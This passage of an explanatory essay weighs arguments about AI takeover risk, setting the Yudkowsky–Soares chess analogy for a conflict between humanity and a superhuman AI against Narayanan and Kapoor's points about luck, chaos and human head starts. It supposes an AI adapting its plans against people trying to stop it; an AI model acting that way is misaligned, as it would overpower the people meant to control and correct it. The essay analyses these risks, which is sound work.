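Once people knew about the result, they could use it to make other predictions. If training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it worse in general, training it on good behaviour might make it better in general. In 2026 OpenAI reported this effect from reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios. The model improved on dozens of tests of aligned and beneficial behaviour, including tests on subjects the training didn't cover. This is encouraging, but forecasters can't tell from either result how far the effects of a given kind of training will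 spread.

### The dispute over the chess comparison

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare a conflict between humanity and a superhuman AI to a chess game against Stockfish. A person playing Stockfish can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will decide the game. They argue that people can likewise expect to lose to a much smarter AI without knowing how. Confidence that Stockfish will win rests on thousands of games. No such record exists for an AI that nobody has built, so the prediction has to rest on an argument that skill will decide the conflict as it decides a chess game.

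Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, also from 2025. They think relatively few real-world tasks allow machines to outperform people by as much as they do in chess. In many others, chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled people may already be near the limit. Their examples are forecasting political events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at either task.

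Chance can greatly reduce a stronger side's advantage. Suppose the stronger side wins 99% of the contests that skill decides and half of those that luck decides. If luck decides 80% of all contests, the stronger side wins 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 60%. By the Elo formula, its lead falls from about 800 points to 70. But a small advantage adds up over many contests. A side that wins 60% of the time has about a 97% chance of winning more than half of 100 independent contests. The objection is therefore strongest for a single event, such as one election, and weaker for a long series of trades or negotiations.

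Good results in games are better evidence about some tasks than about others. Chance plays little part in proving a theorem or finding a flaw in a program, and a computer can often check the answer, so these tasks are more like chess than like predicting an election.

Chaos also limits prediction, because tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the result. AI Impacts, a research group, uses the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so after 12 bounces an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown about 244 million times, to the size of the disks. Measuring the starting position ten times more precisely would make only one or two more bounces predictable. A smarter planner could not do much better, because better calculation can't make up for missing information about the ball.

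This is a good argument against an AI that carries out a fixed plan made years ahead, but a weaker one against an AI that watches and adjusts. A pinball player cannot predict 12 bounces, but can hit the ball again when it comes back. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed pushes can keep some chaotic systems close to a chosen path. Chaos also limits the people trying to stop the AI. It makes the result of a long conflict harder to predict, but we can't tell from this which side it favours.

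The handicap games suggest another reason for doubt. Stockfish beats people who start with the same pieces, but people would control the computers, the electricity and the law at the start of a conflict with AI. Leela can start without a rook and still beat many masters, but probably not the best grandmasters in a slow game, so greater skill does not always overcome a large head start. However, nobody knows how large a chess handicap would be equivalent to people's initial advantage over AI.

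People also learned to beat KataGo with the help of an adversarial policy, but finding the weakness took a great many games against a copy of the program that could not learn from its losses. Yudkowsky and Soares think people will get only one attempt at controlling an AI much smarter than humans, because a failure would leave nobody able to try again. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society over decades, with time to notice failures and correct them. Evidence from chess and Go cannot settle this disagreement, because a player who loses a game can always play another.
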